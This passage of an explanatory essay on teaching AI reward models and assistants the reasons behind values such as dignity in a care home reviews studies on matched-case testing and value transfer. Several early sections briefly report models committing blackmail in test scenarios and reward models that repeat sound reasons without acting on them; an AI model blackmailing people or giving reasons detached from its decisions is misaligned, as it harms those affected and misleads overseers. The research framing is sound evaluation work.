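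The advice examples are the most relevant to learning a reason because the assistant in them advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. Kutasov and colleagues report a rate of zero for this dataset in their introduction, but their later figures imply about 1%. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests could lower the test score without improving behaviour on other measures.

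The researchers also tried selecting training examples with the preference model, Anthropic's name for the reward model it uses in training. The selected examples worked even less well than those that reduced the rate to 15%. The researchers think the preference model was poorly calibrated about what good behaviour looked like in these scenarios. So a reward model trained on people's choices seems to have been a poor guide in an unfamiliar setting, although the researchers don't show whether it had learned the wrong reasons or lacked relevant examples.

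The experiments don't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The most successful instructions also told the assistant to be transparent, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. In the advice dataset, the crucial step was having Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the explanation. A cleaner experiment would keep each recommendation the same and replace its sound explanation with an equally long but irrelevant one.

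The results also come from the developer's tests of its own models. Most of the experiments used supervised training, in which a model imitates examples, and the researchers say only that using the same scenarios in reinforcement learning had similar effects. Avoiding blackmail is also not much like respecting dignity, because nearly everyone agrees that the assistant shouldn't blackmail an engineer, but conscientious nurses disagree about what a resident with advanced dementia is owed. A follower of Killmister would write different explanations for the care home's examples than a follower of Barclay would.

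### Helping people work out their reasons

Designers could let each person supply her own account of the value. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) did this for the value of respect, which is close to one part of dignity. They showed 21 people a game in which a character gathered apples from a grid divided into orchards, some belonging to other characters. Each participant explained whether the character had behaved respectfully in a few examples. A language model then guessed which features the participant was using, suggested others and asked whether they mattered. It also asked about the example it was least certain of. Afterwards, a language model used the whole conversation to judge new examples on that person's behalf.

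These judgments had an average accuracy of 68%, adjusted so that guessing would score 50%. A similar system that collected explanations without the reflective conversation scored 59%. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when any choice would harm someone. The conversation raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, although this gain is uncertain with so few participants.

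The conversations also showed that people understood respect very differently, even in a game about apples. Participants used 12 features in total, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard and whether it collected rubbish before apples. One person relied on a single feature, three people used seven, and only two used exactly the same set. A conventional neural network trained on everyone's choices together scored 48%, no better than guessing, while networks trained separately on 30 choices from each person averaged 59%. Conversation clearly helped, but the system still got many cases wrong.

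In the driving study, where people agreed more, conventional networks trained on 30 choices per person did better than the conversational system. They scored 79% when trained separately for each person and 77% when trained on everyone's choices. Reasons seem most useful when people disagree about what a value means and there are few choices to learn from. Both conditions are likely for dignity. But the conversational system used GPT-3.5, which was already old when the study appeared, and all 30 participants came from one university, so the figures are a weak guide to how well the method would work with nurses and a current model.

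The study also shows how hard it is to collect reasons without changing them. Several participants revised their idea of respect after the language model suggested features they hadn't considered. Blair and colleagues regard this as useful reflection, and it may be. A nurse might realise only when asked that she cares about who reads a resident's notes. But she might also accept a suggestion because it sounds thoughtful. Edelman and colleagues warn that it becomes hard to tell what users themselves want from what they merely accepted when a model proposed it. One safeguard would be to record the nurse's reasons before making any suggestions, then test whether the revised reasons predict her later choices better than the original ones. Some reasons may never become explicit, as with one participant in the driving study who decided several hard cases on "vibes".

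### Repeating a reason and acting on it

Training on even a true and well-stated rationale can teach a model to give the right reasons without changing how it decides. Some reward models write an explanation before they choose between two responses. *R-Align (2026)* calls it "spurious correctness" when such a model picks the right response but gives unsound reasons. Checking only the model's choices would miss this. The opposite can also happen. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough (2026)* describes training a reward model to match human rationales, broken down into checklists. When the training rewarded only the reasoning, the model could make choices that contradicted it.

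Kutasov and colleagues considered a related risk, that a model might memorise Anthropic's constitution without adopting its values. They trained models on documents about the constitution and found that those that recalled it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and were less likely to commit blackmail. This is some evidence against mere memorisation. However, the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved both recall and behaviour without one depending on the other. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

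In the care home, the assistant might recommend a closed door and explain that it stops other people from seeing the resident undressed. For the resident who panics in closed rooms, the same reason supports using a screen instead. An assistant that had only learned to repeat the reason could still recommend closing the door and give the same explanation.

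## Testing whether the reasons were learned

An assistant can repeat a sound reason without acting on it. To find out what it has learned, designers can change one fact about a resident and see whether the scores change as the reason requires.

### Matched cases for the care home

Each of the three tests of inheriting a reason can use two matched cases, involving residents who differ in one respect. The reward model scores the same two responses in both cases, and the designers check whether the gap between the scores changes from one case to the other. Comparing raw scores across the cases would be misleading, because training fixes only the gaps between responses to the same situation.

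A test for privacy without its usual reason could have the carer stay and help in both responses, with the bathroom door shut in one and open in the other. The test would use two residents, one who would hate to be seen from the corridor and one who doesn't mind. Because the carer always stays, a preference for company can't affect the result.

The case of the resident who can't speak after her stroke tests an unusual way to protect control. Staff bathe her in the evening or in the morning without asking her. Her old note says she likes evening baths in one version of the case and morning baths in the other.

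In a test case where parts of dignity conflict, two residents would both rather wash in the evening, when only the shared bathroom is free. The private bathroom is free in the morning. One resident would find the shared bathroom mortifying, and the other wouldn't care.

| Gap between the scores for | First case, if the model learned the reason | Second case, if it learned the reason | Change if it learned the reason | Change if it learned only a surface sign |
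|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door shut, minus door open | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Evening bath, minus morning bath | 2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Evening in the shared bathroom, minus morning in the private one | −2 | 2 | +4 | 0 |

The sizes are illustrative and use a gap of 2 for a choice that 88% of nurses would make. The last column is always zero because the wording of the two responses doesn't change between cases, so a model that scores only closed doors, questions or evening appointments gives each response the same score in both cases. Evening appointments are included because coming back in the evening was the better response in the original example, and a model might simply have learned to favour evenings.

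The expected gaps depend on what dignity is. On Barclay's account, staff might owe every resident a closed door, regardless of what she minds, and the gap in the second door case would stay at 2. Designers should therefore have nurses who supplied none of the training data choose between the same responses. If 88% of them shut the door for the first resident and 50% for the second, the expected gaps are 2 and 0. If 88% shut it for both residents, this test can't distinguish the reason from the sign, and the designers need another case.

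A model might also pass by reacting to the phrase "doesn't mind". Some versions of the case should convey the same fact indirectly, for instance by saying that the resident taught swimming for forty years and was never bothered by communal changing rooms. Testing about twenty versions of each case would show whether the result depends on the wording.

The assistant needs testing too, because training on a good reward model doesn't guarantee good advice. Designers could ask it about each case 100 times and count how often it recommends each response. They should write new cases for this and keep them private, because an assistant that had read about a screen across a bathroom doorway could recommend one without having learned why. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a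 model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

An assistant can answer follow-up questions, unlike a reward model that only gives scores. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging specific steps of a model's argument, on the theory that an imitation of moral reasoning should fail under such questioning. If the assistant recommends shutting the door so that nobody sees the resident, a carer could reply that nobody else is in the building. The assistant should then drop that argument, though it may have other reasons for shutting the door, such as a draught.

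### Changing one thing at a time

The door, note and bathroom cases keep the responses fixed and change the resident. Designers will sometimes want to change a response instead, for example by making it more courteous without giving the resident more control. If a language model rewrites the response, it may also make it longer or smoother.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by rewriting answers twice. A language model exaggerated one feature of an answer, such as its length, and then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. The researchers compared these two versions, so any general effect of rewriting was present in both.

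*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests a suspected reason in both directions, by strengthening it in the lower-scoring response and weakening it in the higher-scoring one. If designers suspect that a reward model rewards control, they could add a choice of bath time to the rota response, which should raise its score, and remove the choice from the evening response, which should lower that score. If only one edit has the expected effect, the scores may depend on something else in the text.

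Other changes should not affect the model's judgment. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the surface of a preferred response, such as its tone or formatting, then measures how much its lead over the rejected response changes and whether the model reverses its choice. This method treats tone as irrelevant, but tone affects whether a response is respectful. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model change one morally irrelevant detail of a dilemma, such as the time of day. But the time of day matters for a resident whose note asks for evening baths. Someone who understands care therefore has to decide which details are irrelevant in each case.

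Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They generated 1,000 short moral cases and added distractions, including unrelated stories, irrelevant details and old chat histories. Eight language models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the distractions. The number of features often changed, but their meaning stayed similar by the researchers' measure. This measure compares the lists automatically, so no one has to judge whether a list is correct.

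This is encouraging, but a model that listed the same features for every case would also be perfectly stable. Kilov and colleagues respond by citing earlier evidence that language models do well on cases without distractions. Their test also covers only which features a model lists. A model could list privacy every time and still give it the wrong weight when scoring two baths, so designers need the matched cases as well.

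### What ordinary accuracy misses

Held-out pairs from the same source as the training data can't show whether a model has learned control or courtesy if the two always occur together there. Even if the source includes some unusual residents, they may barely affect the result. Suppose nurses choose the better response 88% of the time, and the closed door is the wrong answer for the resident in 20 of 1,000 held-out pairs. A model that has learned the reason would match about 88% of the nurses' choices. One that always favours closed doors would match only 12% on those 20 pairs but still about 86.5% overall. Chance could easily move either overall figure by a percentage point, so the designers might not notice the difference.

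*R-Align* reports a comparison in which failing to check the reasons behind a choice seems to have mattered. The researchers used three standard benchmarks to test two reward models that write an explanation before choosing. They also measured how often a correct choice came with an unsound explanation.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound when correct, Qwen3-14B | Unsound when correct, RRM-32B |
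|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The researchers then used each reward model to train a copy of the same assistant. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but only the assistant trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions. The one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to expect this difference. However, the comparison covers only two reward models, which differ in other ways. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, also supplied the reference explanations and judged whether other models' explanations matched them.

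Tests that use matched cases don't rely on explanations. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human judgments on 100 pairs of responses for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The reward models and language-model judges they tested disagreed with the human majority on about 39% of these pairs. They then trained reward models further on examples in which the response exaggerating the feature lost. Disagreement fell to about 33%, but the models' overall score on a standard benchmark stayed about the same, so that score gave little sign that they had come to rely less on surface features.

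### Whether training on one value reaches another

Dignity, privacy and respect are related ideas, so designers might hope that training on one will also improve the others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied this transfer using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They started with 211 desired behaviours from the document, removed those they couldn't test in a single exchange, and merged duplicates.

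The researchers trained separate models on 49 of these values. They used four base models (a smaller and a larger one from each of the Olmo and Qwen families) and two training methods. One method trained the model directly on 4,000 preference pairs per value, in which one response clearly followed the value better than the other. The second method trained the model to imitate 5,000 generated responses that followed the value.

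To test the results, they generated 11,188 scenarios that each set two values against each other. A language model scored how far each response followed the value of interest. The average score for a value, a, lies between 0 and 1. If training on value v₁ changes the average for value v₂ from a to a′, the transfer is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least a

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if a′ is less than a

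For example, a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 covers a quarter of the remaining distance to 1, so G is 0.25. A fall from 0.6 to 0.45 removes a quarter of the original score, so G is −0.25.

Training moved models towards the chosen value by 0.26 to 0.42 on average, depending on the base model and the method. It often changed other values too. For the smaller Qwen model trained on preference pairs, the average effect was 0.33 on the chosen value, and the average absolute effect on the others was 0.18. The pattern of transfer was fairly similar across base models and methods, with an average correlation of 0.76.

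Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the transfer before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost useless as a predictor, with a correlation of 0.05 with transfer.

Similarity inside the model predicted transfer better. For each value, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations on responses that followed the value and subtracted the average on responses that went against it. The similarity between two values' differences had a correlation of 0.45 with transfer between those values. No measure of this kind could have had a correlation much higher than 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty might affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty.

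None of the 66 values is dignity or privacy, but five come close to the other parts of dignity:

| Value | What it asks of the assistant |
|---|---|
| Respecting user autonomy | Voice any concerns, then help with the approach the user has chosen |
| Personal autonomy in risky choices | Help with legal risks that mainly affect the user, without repeated lectures |
| Respecting rational agency | Persuade with reasons, not with fear or false urgency |
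| Non-condescending engagement | Discuss complex or mature topics without talking down to the user |
| Care for non-principals | Be honest and considerate towards third parties, including vulnerable people |

The first four values concern how the assistant treats its own user. In the care home, the user is the carer and the resident is a third party, so the last value may be the most relevant. An assistant could fully respect the carer's autonomy by helping him bathe the resident against her will. Liu and colleagues present heat maps of transfer between individual values. They also released code and data that could help other researchers examine how training on non-condescending engagement affects consideration for third parties.

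The correlation of 0.05 means that related wording is weak evidence about where transfer will occur. Training on dignity could still affect privacy, since transfer between values was common. But the fact that dictionaries and nursing codes mention the two together isn't enough reason for designers to assume that training on "dignity" covers privacy.

The study also didn't test whether training on a composite value affects its components, or the reverse. The values it tested are mostly separate behaviours, and a composite value may affect its components more reliably than one behaviour affects another. The researchers merged near-duplicate values before they began, and they wrote no conflict scenarios for the 116 pairs of values with the most similar descriptions. Similar wording might be a better predictor of transfer between values as close as "dignity" and "respectful treatment".

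In another experiment relevant to naming a value's parts, they trained a Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted into a conversation a reply that violated the set, as though the model had written it. Models returned to the values more reliably when the six had similar internal activations (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions had no clear effect. If control, privacy and respectful treatment turn out to have dissimilar activations, an assistant trained on all three might return to them less reliably after a violation, though the experiment used random sets of values rather than parts of a composite value.

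In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on each of 15 values, including privacy, added an instruction to express the value, and labelled the values in the models' writing on political topics. Among models already trained to follow instructions, respect was one of the five values expressed most often after training on 12 of the 15 values, including both privacy and violence, so it was probably part of their usual style. Among base models without that training, respect was in the top five for only 6 of the 15, and after training on privacy it ranked second. This suggests some connection between privacy and respect, but respectful writing about a topic such as cryptocurrency is weak evidence that a model can predict when a resident wants the door shut.

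### Good judgment and better care

An assistant could pass every matched case without improving anyone's bath, because it might correctly recommend an evening bath in a home that has no evening staff, or carers might ignore it. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) separate tests of how well a model reasons about values from measurements of its effect on people's lives. To measure effects, they recommend long-term studies that combine people's own reports with observation. Because these studies take a long time, they also suggest tracking short-term signs, such as changes in a person's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others.

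These measures mostly concern the user, but the care home would have to study residents as well as carers. A trial could randomly assign homes to use the assistant or continue as before, and an outsider could then privately ask residents the ASCOT question on dignity. About a quarter of service users in the UK study felt undermined at least sometimes. Detecting a fall from 25% to 15% would take about 250 residents in each group, and more because residents of the same home share carers.

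Laukkonen and colleagues also ask whether an AI system helps people develop or makes them dependent on it. After six months, the researchers could give carers an unfamiliar case, such as a resident who objects to being shaved, to handle without the assistant. If carers who had used the assistant did worse than those who hadn't, the home might be relying on software for judgment its staff used to have.

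The assistant could do well in a trial without having learned the right reasons. If it had learned only to recommend courtesy, residents might still feel better treated, and the problem would appear only when a polite carer overruled someone. Residents may also report fewer problems because they have come to expect less. The trial and the matched cases can therefore give different results, and a home would want both.

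### A direct test of the whole against its parts

No published study seems to have trained one model on dignity and another on its parts and compared them. Designers could run such a study with two sets of paired responses. One set would come from ordinary care records, in which control and courtesy usually occur together. Writers would write the other so that control, privacy and respectful treatment vary independently.

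For each collection, one group of nurses would make 6,000 overall judgments about dignity, each on a different pair. Another group would also give 6,000 answers, but on only 1,500 pairs, answering one question about each part and making one overall judgment per pair. The model would learn the weights from these overall judgments. This would produce four reward models for roughly equal amounts of the nurses' time. Comparing the two groups would show the benefit of naming the parts, and comparing the two collections would show the benefit of separating the parts in the data.

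A fifth reward model would learn only courtesy, from pairs that give the resident the same control and privacy but differ in politeness. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) used a similar control in a study of reward models trained on harmful advice. The control was 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair labelled as better. The original reward model had preferred the politer answer in only 40% of pairs, so training on them gave it a real but harmless preference to learn. In the care home study, the courtesy model would show how much of any improvement came from politeness alone.

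All five models would score the same held-out pairs and matched cases, as well as pairs that differ only in something missing from the designers' list, such as whether the resident gets her own clothes back. It takes about 300 matched cases to distinguish a model that passes 70% of them from one that passes 80%. The designers should also repeat the training with several base models, since a single run could succeed by luck.

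The formula for G can then measure how much training on overall judgments improves a model's judgment of one part of the value. Suppose the starting model is right on 50% of the privacy cases, a model trained on privacy judgments is right on 80%, and the model trained on overall judgments is right on 74%. G is 0.6 for privacy training and 0.48 for overall training, so overall training had 80% of the effect of direct training. But if the courtesy model also reached 72%, the privacy cases would probably be measuring tone, and the designers would have to rewrite them.

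If the model trained on overall judgments did as well on the matched cases as the one trained on named parts, and better on the cases involving clothes, designers would have little reason to name the parts. They would have good reason to name them if the two models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs but the one trained on named parts did clearly better on the matched cases. Both models might also fail after training on ordinary records and pass after training on the constructed pairs. The choice of cases would then matter more than the question nurses were asked, although the writers would still have needed a list of parts to construct the pairs.

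All four models might handle the note and the choice of bathroom correctly but still reward the closed door for the resident who doesn't mind being seen. The most likely explanation would be that the training cases seldom included what residents minded. Collecting more judgments of either kind wouldn't fix that, so the designers would need to ask residents what they mind and add their answers to the descriptions.
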